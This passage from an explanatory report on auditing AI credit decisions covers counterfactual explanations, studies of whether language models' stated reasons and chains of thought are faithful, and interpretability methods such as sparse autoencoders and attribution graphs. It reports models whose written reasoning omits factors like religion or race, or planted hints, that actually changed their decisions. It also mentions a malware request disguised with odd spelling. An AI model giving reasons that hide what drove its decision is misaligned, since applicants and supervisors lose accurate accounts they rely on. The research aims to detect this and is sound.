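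Retraining causes another failure. If the lender's next model gives only 0.8 points for each percentage point cut from utilisation, the applicant who cuts hers by 30 percentage points gains 24 points and is refused again at 614. The letter still correctly explains the original decision, and becomes false only if the lender wrote it as a promise. "You would have been approved" is therefore safer than "you will be approved", and the letter should add that the model may change.

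To check a counterfactual, an examiner reruns the model with the stated change, then with smaller changes and changes to other inputs. The extra runs are needed because a lender that tells an applicant to halve her debts when a 10% reduction would have been enough has given a true but misleading answer.

### Can an explanation show that the decision was wrong?

An applicant may think the lender misjudged her, and so not want to change anything. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that popular explanation methods cannot help her prove it. They call a refusal wrong if her true probability of repaying, given correct data, is above the lender's threshold. They prove that counterfactuals and LIME can reveal at most an error *somewhere* near her. The same is true of Anchors, which finds simple conditions under which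 the model almost always gives the same answer.

Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she earned €10 more a month. She objects that €10 cannot matter and that people so alike should get the same decision. If she is right, the model's decision is wrong either for her or for the hypothetical applicant with the extra €10. If it is wrong for the hypothetical applicant, the lender should refuse both.

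Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that they think can overturn a decision:

- other models, as well supported as the lender's, that would have approved the applicant;
- an error in her data whose correction reverses the result;
- relevant facts that the model did not take into account.

Their proof is sound for the question they pose, but the contrast with explanations is less sharp than it seems, because the second kind of evidence combines a counterfactual with a document. If the lender writes that regular salary payments would have raised her score above the pass mark, and she proves that her salary was paid into another account, the refusal can't stand. She learned from the counterfactual which fact to prove, though it proved nothing by itself. Freiesleben and colleagues in effect accept this, since they want applicants to be able to run the model on alternative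 data.

The first kind of evidence would be a good reason to have an employee review the case, but hardly enough to reverse the decision. If 30 of 100 equally good models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse her, at least 30 of them are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct, but this doesn't show that the lender's model is one of them.

By design, they also leave out ethical objections, such as a complaint that the lender should not have counted age at all. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also cites the concern that laypeople may lack the statistical knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms, but describes counterfactuals as less open to this criticism.

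A European lender that gives an applicant a counterfactual may satisfy her right to an explanation without giving her an effective way to contest the decision. To contest it, she also needs to see the data the lender used about her, and someone at the lender has to consider the evidence she sends.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can decide on an application and write the reasons for its decision, often after a long passage of reasoning called a *chain of thought*. The model produces the reasons and the chain of thought in the same way as any other text. Either can leave out what changed the answer, even if it reads like an account of the decision.

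In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven language models from 2025 cited the factors that affected their decisions on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another language model proposed factors that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor. The researchers compared the decisions and checked whether the tested models' reasoning cited that factor. Factors that the models rarely cited, including gender, ethnicity, English proficiency and the formality of the writing, shifted approval rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

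Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases in which the decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and acceptable in the other. The researchers reported only factors that a model cited in at most 30% of flipped cases, so the 12.4% doesn't show how often models typically disclose the factors that affect their decisions.

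Experiments with planted hints give a broader estimate. Researchers include a hint to the answer in the question, select the cases where it influenced the model, and count how often the model's reasoning mentions it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such hints significantly more often than other models. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, with a range from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second way of classifying the same kind of response gave 82.6%. On these figures, the reasoning omitted an influence on the answer in roughly one in six to one in three cases.

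*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a model's stated reasons can still help people predict what it will do on related inputs. It also documents a bad failure, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave her occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed her race from White to Black and her marital status from never married to divorced, the model reversed its prediction, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

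A supervisor can look for such omissions without access to the model's internals by applying the paired design of Arcuschin and colleagues to the lender's own model and applications. When the researchers planted hidden biases in a model, their procedure found 85% of them. However, the test finds only factors that somebody thought to check, and the two versions of an application may differ in more than the intended factor. The examiner also needs many pairs, because one flipped decision proves little if the model can answer the same question differently twice. The later section on audit reports covers how many notices to sample.

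The stated reason needs a different test. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose among short profiles, mostly on questions about films and people, and to state what a rejected profile lacked. In about 32% of specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. Where the fact was absent, Rastogi inserted a sentence supplying it and asked again. As a control, he inserted an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

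In only one of three set-ups did the missing fact change the choice significantly more often than the irrelevant sentence did. The irrelevant sentence had a clearer effect, changing the choice more often when added to the profile the model's output had criticized than to one it had not mentioned. An examiner who adds the "missing" proof of employment to a loan file and sees the decision change should therefore also try adding something irrelevant, to find out whether any edit would have changed the decision.

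Some lenders may use a language model only to write the letter explaining another system's decision. Arunkumar tested 20 models on this task, using refusals made under written rules. In one case, a family was refused public housing because it had too many assets and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. A model told the family only about the assets. That reason was true, but a family that acted on it alone would be refused again.

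When a refusal had several reasons, knowing that an explanation cited a true one was almost no help in predicting whether acting on the explanation could reverse the decision. The strongest commercial models named enough facts to reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of these refusals, while models small enough to run on modest hardware did so in 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average fell to 84%.

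Language models are also poor at finding the smallest change to an input that would change their own prediction. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) asked models to make such changes. Their edits usually changed the prediction but were far larger than necessary. Arunkumar recommends computing the reasons from the decision system and giving them to the language model to put into words. An examiner can then compare the letter with the computed reasons, make the changes the letter suggests and rerun the decision system.

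## Finding features inside the model with sparse autoencoders

Reruns on changed data test only the concepts that somebody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders are the standard method for finding others, because they derive candidate features from the model's activations. They do find such concepts, but they also miss, split and merge features, and the usual quality scores often don't reveal these errors.

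### How the method works

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model under study, which itself stays unchanged. Its *encoder* turns the list of activations h into a much longer list z, with one value for each latent:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

For each latent, the encoder measures how far h extends along a learned direction (a row of U), adds a learned constant from b, and replaces a negative result with zero. A latent *fires* when its value is above zero.

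The *dictionary* D contains another learned direction for each latent. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant c:

ĥ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + c

This is the same kind of sum as in the superposition hypothesis, with latents in place of features. Researchers choose the number of latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 32 per dimension, which would mean 32,768 latents for the larger version of Nubank's nuFormer. Each of the paper's dictionaries took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so cost alone would rarely stop a bank from training one.

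Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make this loss as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term, the *reconstruction loss*, is the squared difference between the real and the rebuilt activations. With this term alone, the autoencoder could combine thousands of latents for every applicant, and none of them would have to mean anything. The second term, the *sparsity penalty*, increases the loss for every latent that fires, in proportion to its value. This encourages the autoencoder to describe each applicant with few latents, on the assumption that few features are present. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

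The penalty also shrinks the latents' values. Suppose the activations contain one feature with value 1, and the dictionary has the right direction for it. If the latent's value is z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the latent's value is therefore 0.95 instead of 1. In one of Bal's small networks, correcting this shrinkage raised the values of active latents by 22.5% on average and removed 91% of the reconstruction error. A design called TopK avoids the problem by dropping the penalty and instead keeping a fixed number of the largest latents for each input and setting the rest to zero.

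### How latents get their descriptions

After training, each latent has a number but no description. To describe it, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. For a credit model, these inputs might be payment histories. Since a dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents, researchers usually have a language model read the inputs and write the descriptions.

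Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts on which a latent fired strongly and asked for a short description. They then gave a separate copy of the model the description and 100 other texts, half of which made the latent fire, and asked it to predict which ones did. The share of correct predictions is the latent's *automated interpretability* score, and guessing would give 0.5.

People can also find convincing descriptions for directions that mean nothing. In a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, reviewed by Shi and colleagues, people looked for patterns in the sentences that ranked highest along directions in the language model BERT. They found patterns for 80% of the neurons and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. They also described one neuron in three incompatible ways, depending on which of three collections of text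 the sentences came from. A lender that labels a latent "income is irregular" after looking at credit card customers should therefore test the label on other customers too, such as those with car loans.

### Concepts nobody named in advance

In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained dictionaries on the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million ever fired. Shi and colleagues report that the researchers found latents that appeared to respond to many things, including security flaws in code, bias, flattery and deception. When the researchers forced selected latents to high values, the model's output changed in line with the latents' descriptions. This is level 5 evidence on the six-step scale for the latents they tested.

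However, the researchers picked those latents from their successes and tuned the strength of each intervention by hand. They expected their dictionaries to be orders of magnitude short of a complete inventory of the model's features. For a supervisor, this kind of result is most useful as a list of possible influences to test. If a latent seems to respond to payments to a religious organisation, the supervisor can edit such payments and rerun the model, a test that nobody might otherwise have thought to run.

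Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, tested concepts closer to those in a lender's files. They took 26 factors that legal experts use to compare American trade-secret cases, such as whether the secret's owner took security measures. In published dictionaries for three small language models, they looked for the single latent that best separated passages with each factor from passages without it. These latents had AUCs between 0.86 and 1.00.

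This evidence is weaker than it appears because the latents may respond to wording instead of the legal concept. A simple classifier that looked only at words and word pairs separated the passages almost perfectly. In one model, the same latent was the best match both for "the information could be reverse-engineered" and for "the defendant actually reverse-engineered it". A lender relying on a latent like that could confuse customers who might miss a payment with customers who have missed one. Zhang and Ashley also ran no interventions, so it is unknown whether any of these latents affects the models' conclusions.

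### Absorption

A latent can fail to fire on inputs that clearly contain the concept in the latent's description. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traced one form of this failure to the sparsity penalty. This form occurs when one feature implies another, as "has mortgage arrears" implies "has arrears".

Let w₁ and w₂ be directions of length one at right angles to each other, with w₁ representing arrears of any kind and w₂ representing mortgage arrears. The activations are w₁ for an applicant with only non-mortgage arrears, and w₁ + w₂ for one with mortgage arrears. In the straightforward dictionary, latent 1 reads and writes w₁, and latent 2 reads and writes w₂. In the absorbing dictionary, latent 1 reads w₁ − w₂ but writes w₁, and latent 2 reads w₂ but writes w₁ + w₂. Both dictionaries rebuild every applicant's activations exactly.

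| Applicant | Straightforward dictionary: latents that fire | Sum of values | Absorbing dictionary: latents that fire | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrears | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Other arrears only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mortgage arrears | 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If 8% of applicants have other arrears only and 2% have mortgage arrears, the average sum falls from 0.12 to 0.10. There is also a smooth path between the two solutions. If latent 1 reads w₁ − δw₂ and latent 2 writes w₂ + δw₁, the reconstruction stays exact for every δ between 0 and 1, and the average sum is

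p₁ + p₂(2 − δ)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of applicants with other arrears only and with mortgage arrears. The sum falls steadily as δ rises. Many autoencoders keep dictionary directions at length one, in which case latent 2 needs a value of 1.41 to rebuild w₁ + w₂, but that is still less than 2.

The derivation shows that the penalty favours absorption in this case, but it doesn't prove that training always produces it. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder on four artificial features. It learned one latent for each feature when the features occurred independently, but learned the absorbing solution when one feature occurred only together with another.

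An auditor who used the absorbing dictionary would see the "arrears" latent at zero for every applicant with mortgage arrears, and might conclude that arrears played no part in their refusals. Checking the latent's strongest examples would not reveal the mistake, because they would all be people with arrears. A recognisable subgroup that has the property but never makes the latent fire is a sign of absorption.

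Chanin and colleagues found such a case in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", for which a second latent fired instead. The second latent's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first's, but it fired about five times as strongly. Removing the second latent sharply reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter of "short". Removing it had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" part out of its direction.

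Across hundreds of dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 0.35, and they were higher in dictionaries with more latents and fewer active at once. The rate is the number of absorbed cases divided by the number of words whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly. Chanin and colleagues consider it an underestimate because they counted only cases where the main latents stayed at zero and a single other latent clearly took over. Shi and colleagues point out that the rate also depends on thresholds set by hand. All these figures come from a spelling task, so they show that absorption can be common, but not how common it would be in a credit model.

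A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reduces the problem by requiring a small set of general latents to rebuild the activations without the specialised ones. In one comparison on Gemma-2-2B, it cut absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less of the variance.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Researchers often count a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction points almost the same way as the feature. Bal checked whether the matching latents also fire, using the small network that stores 22 features in 8 dimensions. He trained a good dictionary and a deliberately degraded one, found the latent closest to each feature, and tested it on inputs that contained only that feature.

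In the good dictionary, 2 of the 22 latents never fired, although their directions matched almost perfectly. In the degraded one, 17 of 22 never fired. Those 17 were the best matches available, but Bal identifies only one as similar enough to pass the usual test for recovery, so his abstract overstates the result by describing all 17 as having passed. In a rerun, 2 of 22 recovered features failed in the good dictionary and 3 of 18 in the degraded one.

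The two failures in the good dictionary come from pairs of features stored in opposite directions, like the stopped salary and the payday loan in h = f₁ − f₂. The dictionary learned only one direction for each pair. In the credit example, the latent for that direction would fire for stopped salaries but not for payday loans, because the ReLU turns the negative readings for payday loans into zero. If we ignored sign when comparing directions, both features would appear to be recovered.

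Better training does not remove this failure, since a more accurate dictionary only matches the shared axis more closely. Yet when Bal forced one of these latents to a negative value, the missing feature appeared in the network's output with little effect on the others. A lender could therefore use such a latent to change how the model treats payday loans, but not to monitor whether the model has detected one. Testing for the failure takes little effort, because it only requires running applicants known to have the property through the model and counting how often the latent fires. Bal also tried this test on a published dictionary for the language model GPT-2. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a reasonably close latent, and one of the seven never fired, but seven is too few to estimate a failure rate.

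### Splitting, dictionary width and random seeds

A dictionary can also split one concept across several latents. This can be harmless, as when Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lower-case l. But the training loss can reward splitting even when the data contain no finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with just two underlying features, in which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. In GPT-2, the same researchers found a simple two-valued property spread over at least ten latents, each firing on a small set of texts with no evident meaning.

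If a credit model's dictionary split "income is irregular" in this way, removing one latent would affect only some of the applicants with irregular income, and the auditor would underestimate how much the property matters. To detect splitting, the auditor can train a small classifier on one latent and then add another. A clear improvement suggests the concept is spread over both.

An autoencoder with too few latents makes the opposite error and merges features that often occur together. No single number of latents avoids every problem. Karvonen and colleagues applied SAEBench, a 2025 suite of eight tests, to more than 200 dictionaries. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design, but it worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka.

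Latents can also be broken down into smaller parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the latent directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. It explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four components per latent. In an earlier experiment that Chanin and colleagues cite, a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

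Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point (the *seed*) can produce different latents. How much the latents differ depends on the training method. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in one small dictionary had a similar counterpart in another. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that reappear carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others mostly respond to rare surface details, but the *subspace* (set of directions) they occupy together does reappear.

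Different training runs can find the same subspace but choose different directions within it. One run might produce latents for irregular income and overdue rent, while another might produce the pair from the earlier example, overall strain and the difference, which describes the same plane. A finding about the plane could still hold after retraining, but a finding about "latent 4127" applies only to the dictionary that contains it, so a lender that reports such a finding has to keep that dictionary.

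### High scores for partly random dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a trained language model's true features, so researchers judge dictionaries by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores on dictionaries that had little chance to learn the right directions. They froze the dictionary or the encoder at random values, or let the dictionary directions move only slightly from a random start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, such a small movement has practically no chance of reaching a given feature.

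| Score | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model's answers without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training did make some difference. When the dictionary directions were fixed, explained variance dropped to about 0.57 and the score for changing facts to about 0.55. In repeated runs on several layers and models, full training gave significantly better results on the last two scores in about two-thirds of the comparisons. Still, a lender that reports an automated interpretability score of 0.87 has not shown that its dictionary contains the network's own features, since a partly random dictionary can score as high.

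Korznikov and colleagues ran a more direct check on artificial data, generating activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average and some far more common than others. All four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. If credit models behave similarly, sparse autoencoders are most likely to miss features for unusual circumstances, such as living on a foster-care allowance. Applicants in those circumstances may most need an explanation.

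The benchmarks are also noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the tests in SAEBench. Two of them remove latents and measure the effect on probes. Both gave lower scores the longer a dictionary trained, at least at some settings. One also ranked a dictionary with perfectly correct latents below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

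Chanin also trained four similar dictionaries three times each. The four designs differed by more than the variation between random seeds on only 7 of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. If a supplier claims after one training run that its dictionary is better than a close competitor's, the difference may therefore be luck. Automated interpretability gave fairly repeatable results, but Chanin could not check it against known features, because his artificial features have no meaning that a language model could describe.

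### Where trained dictionaries do better than random ones

Some tests do separate trained dictionaries from random controls. In one, described by Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues used a network trained on records of chess games, where the true position of every piece is known. They scored how well the best single latent identified each property of the board, and how well the latents together could reconstruct the board.

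| Activations from | Best single latents | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Trained chess network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Same network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The dictionaries captured information that the network had learned from the games, but not all of it, since linear probes scored 0.98 on both measures.

Makelov and colleagues tested causal control in GPT-2 on a task where the model must identify who receives something in a sentence. They checked whether editing a few latents had the same effect as replacing the model's activations with those from a different sentence. A dictionary with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained dictionaries. This test is harder to pass by accident than automated interpretability, because the edits have to reproduce a specific change in behaviour.

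Poor results can also come from choosing the wrong latents. Wu and colleagues compared ways of *steering* a language model, which means changing its activations so that a chosen concept appears in its output. On a scale from 0 to 2, steering with latents chosen by their automatic descriptions scored 0.165, while asking the model for the concept scored 0.894. When Jørgensen and Hansen labelled and selected latents using known examples, steering worked almost as well as a standard method of retraining the model, though asking still worked better. Wu and colleagues had apparently chosen the wrong latents because they relied on automatic descriptions, and a lender that does the same could make the same mistake.

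### Why these failures do not refute superposition

Superposition is a claim about how a network stores features, and a sparse autoencoder is one way to estimate what those features are. In the absorption example, the two features had perpendicular directions, yet the penalty still favoured a dictionary with a misleading latent. That error came from the autoencoder's training loss, so it is not evidence for or against superposition in the network. The two failures in Bal's good dictionary do depend on superposition, because they occur where two features share one axis.

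The results with partly random dictionaries also discredit certain scores. Korznikov and colleagues describe these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and do not reject the method.

It can be hard to tell whether the dictionary is wrong. If one latent responds to both irregular income and payday loans, the autoencoder may have merged two features, or the credit model itself may represent them as one. Only further evidence about the credit model can settle which. Some features may also not suit the method. Shi and colleagues cite language models that represent the days of the week around a circle, which an autoencoder tends to cover with many latents, each responding to a small part of it.

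A lender therefore cannot cite the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders as evidence that its network contains no hidden features. If it searches a dictionary for a nationality latent and finds none, it also cannot tell a supervisor that the model doesn't represent nationality. The feature may be split among several latents, absorbed into more specific ones, or missing from the dictionary because it is rare.

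## Tracing how internal features produce a decision

A dictionary lists candidate features but doesn't show how the model uses them. A lender that writes "our model detected that your income is irregular" also needs to know what activated the latent behind that statement and how the latent affected the score. Researchers try to trace these steps with *transcoders*, which replace part of a network's computation with a simpler one that people can follow step by step.

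### From transcoders to a graph

A transformer alternates between two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information from one position in a sequence to another, such as from an old payment to a recent one. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input.

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point in the network. A transcoder takes what enters an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, using a few latents from a large dictionary. This makes it easy to calculate how one latent affects another. If latent i has value zᵢ and writes direction Dᵢ, and a later latent j reads direction uⱼ, the direct contribution of i to j is

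zᵢ × (Dᵢ · uⱼ)

The second factor measures how well the two directions line up, and it is the same for every applicant. If a "salary stopped" latent has the value 2 and the second factor is 0.3, the latent adds 0.6 to the input of an "income is irregular" latent. If that latent fires only when its input is above 1, other latents have to add more than 0.4. Without the transcoder, no factor would be fixed, because an MLP layer's response to one latent depends on everything else the layer receives.

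In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained *cross-layer transcoders* for two Anthropic language models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single latent can represent information that the network passes along repeatedly. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents, and the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million.

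They use these latents to draw an *attribution graph* for one input and one output. Its nodes are the input symbols, the active latents, the output, and *error nodes* for whatever the transcoder missed. Its edges are contributions like the 0.6 above. Even a short text can produce millions of edges, so they keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, then group similar latents by hand.

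When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, the graph shows one path that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. To test this, the researchers suppressed the latents for a final 6, and the model answered 98, which keeps the correct tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

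### Why the substitute matches exactly

Simply replacing the MLP layers with transcoders gives a poor copy of the network. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the copy and the original agreed on the most likely next word for only 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases.

To draw a graph, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy for the one input they are studying. They record the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from the others, and hold them fixed. They do the same with the factors that rescale the activations. Then they add an error node at every layer and position. If an MLP layer outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error node supplies 3. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output.

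The match would be exact with any transcoder, because the error node adds whatever the transcoder misses. If the transcoder always predicted zero, the error node would supply 10 and the match would still be perfect, although nobody would have learned anything about the network. An exact match therefore doesn't prove that a supplier understands a credit model.

The match also holds only for that input. If an examiner changes the applicant's income, the error node still supplies 3, while the real gap may now be 5. Ameisen and colleagues therefore made the same changes inside the copy and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies compounded over later layers. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation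 of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent.

That makes the graphs a good source of hypotheses, but some tests of them are easier to pass than they look. When attention is held fixed, testing a direct edge largely repeats the calculation that produced it, so only the effects further along the path really test the graph. The researchers also usually reported the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect, and they often had to push latents well below zero before the output changed.

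### How much the graphs leave out

Two scores each measure how much of a graph consists of latents rather than error nodes. Both use the absolute values of the edge weights, rescaled so that the weights entering each node add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. The *replacement score* is the share of total path strength, from input to output, on paths that avoid error nodes. The *completeness score* is the share of the input to influential nodes that comes from something other than an error node, so it gives partial credit when error nodes supply only some of that input.

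On the 18-layer model, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer and the same total number of latents. Even in the cross-layer transcoder's graph, 39% of the weighted path influence ran through the residual. Shi and colleagues quote these figures as a general comparison, but Ameisen and colleagues list them beside sample graphs for a single sentence, so they may not be averages.

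The completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length probably explains the difference. If error nodes supply a fifth of every node's input, 64% of the strength of two-step paths avoids them, compared with only 41% for four-step paths. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths, from an average of 3.7 steps to 2.3 in another sample.

Each of the following figures has a different denominator, so none of them can stand in for another.

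| Measure | Model | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 18-layer model | Error in the predicted MLP outputs, relative to their size | 11.5% |
| Same next word | 18-layer model | Test prompts on which the uncorrected copy agrees with the original | 50% |
| Replacement score | 18-layer model | Weighted paths that avoid error nodes | 0.61 |
| Satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts whose graph the researchers found informative | About a quarter |

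The first three rows describe the same transcoder, so a supplier could truthfully report an error of 11.5% for a tool that leaves 39% of the path influence unexplained. The last figure comes from a companion study by Lindsey and colleagues, who called it difficult to quantify precisely. As Shi and colleagues point out, it is the Lindsey team's own judgment.

Some graphs fail because the answer depends mainly on where the model attends, which the graphs don't explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph traced the answer "B" to the text of option B, but didn't show how the model picked out 1945 as correct. The same problem could arise with a credit model that reads a payment history, since its decision may depend mostly on which payments it attends to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*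 (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

Tracing also works poorly on unusual inputs. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with odd spelling, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its origin. The graph for an applicant with an unusual payment history might be just as uninformative.

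The graphs also show only active latents, although an inactive one can matter just as much. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for "can't answer" that familiar names suppress, so explaining why it made something up means explaining why those latents were inactive. Loan refusals often depend on something the applicant lacks, such as a regular salary. Researchers can look for relevant inactive latents by comparing two similar inputs, but they have to think of the right comparison.

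A supervisor would ideally want an upper limit on how much the omitted computation could affect the decision. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes research towards such guarantees, but so far it is only an agenda, without a tool that an auditor could use.

### Reading the weights instead

A graph covers one applicant. The factors Dᵢ · uⱼ are fixed across inputs, so one could use them to study how a model treats applicants in general, but superposition makes them misleading.

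Suppose a latent for high risk responds to the direction for "income is irregular", and the direction for "shops abroad" overlaps with that direction by 0.3. The calculated connection from "shops abroad" to high risk is then 0.3, even if training never linked the two. A real but weak connection from a third feature might also be 0.3. Olah and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found this kind of overlap in toy models, where no threshold separated real connections from interference. Olah and colleagues described their report as low-confidence. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest positive weights connected latents that were never active together in their sample.

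Ameisen and colleagues tried giving more weight to connections between latents that often fire together. This removed many meaningless connections, but it handles inhibition badly because a latent that always suppresses another will never fire alongside it. It could also hide a connection that matters only in a rare combination of circumstances.

*Parameter decomposition* splits the network's weights into parts instead of using latents. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), each part of a weight matrix reads one direction and writes one direction, and the parts must add up to the original matrix. A matrix may have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. As few parts as possible should matter for any one input.

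It must also be possible to remove any combination of the pieces marked as unimportant without changing the model's output. Suppose one piece adds 5 points to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removed only the pair would wrongly call both unimportant. Removing either one alone would reveal the mistake. Since nobody can test every combination, the training procedure searches for the ones that change the output most.

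Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found between 6,500 and 7,000 active pieces. That number barely changed when they allowed eight times as many pieces as in the smallest run, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew with the size of the dictionary. This suggests that the method does not simply split features more finely when allowed more pieces. The method also covers attention layers, and the researchers used it to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

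The decomposition still fails its own strictest test. After 320 steps of searching, Shi and colleagues found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal drastically changed the model's output. They add that nobody has tested whether the method separates real connections from interference in a case where the answer is known. The model is also small, with about one-fifteenth as many parameters as Revolut's largest PRAGMA model.

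### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers also search automatically for a *circuit*, a part of the network that is enough to produce a behaviour across many inputs. An early method by Conmy and colleagues tested components one at a time, and later methods estimate the effects of all components at once. Marks and colleagues applied one of these later methods to latents in Pythia-70M. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. But the circuits they interpreted were smaller and reproduced only about a fifth of the behaviour. Removing the main error nodes also severely disrupted the model.

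More than one circuit can reproduce the same behaviour. For example, a credit model might deduct 30 points if at least one of two neurons fires, and both might fire for exactly the applicants with irregular income. A circuit that includes either neuron alone would then reproduce every score. Even the any-combination rule allows either neuron to be the important one if the decomposition treats them as separate pieces.

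In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also suggested that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

Large models show something similar. When the 18-layer model completes the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to …", its per-layer graph contains a chain of seven latents for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer graph merges them into the first layer. The per-layer graph also shows latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph omits. Both graphs match the model's output exactly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works as the per-layer graph shows, the cross-layer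 graph misdescribes the mechanism.

For a lender, the practical answer from Méloux and colleagues is probably good enough when two circuits lead to the same reason, as with the two neurons for irregular income. It isn't enough if one circuit runs through income and the other through nationality. The lender then needs an intervention that would have a different result depending on which account is correct.

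### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, does less than an attribution graph but is much simpler to use. It translates activations into words that the model is inclined to produce. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it for each layer as an average derivative:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

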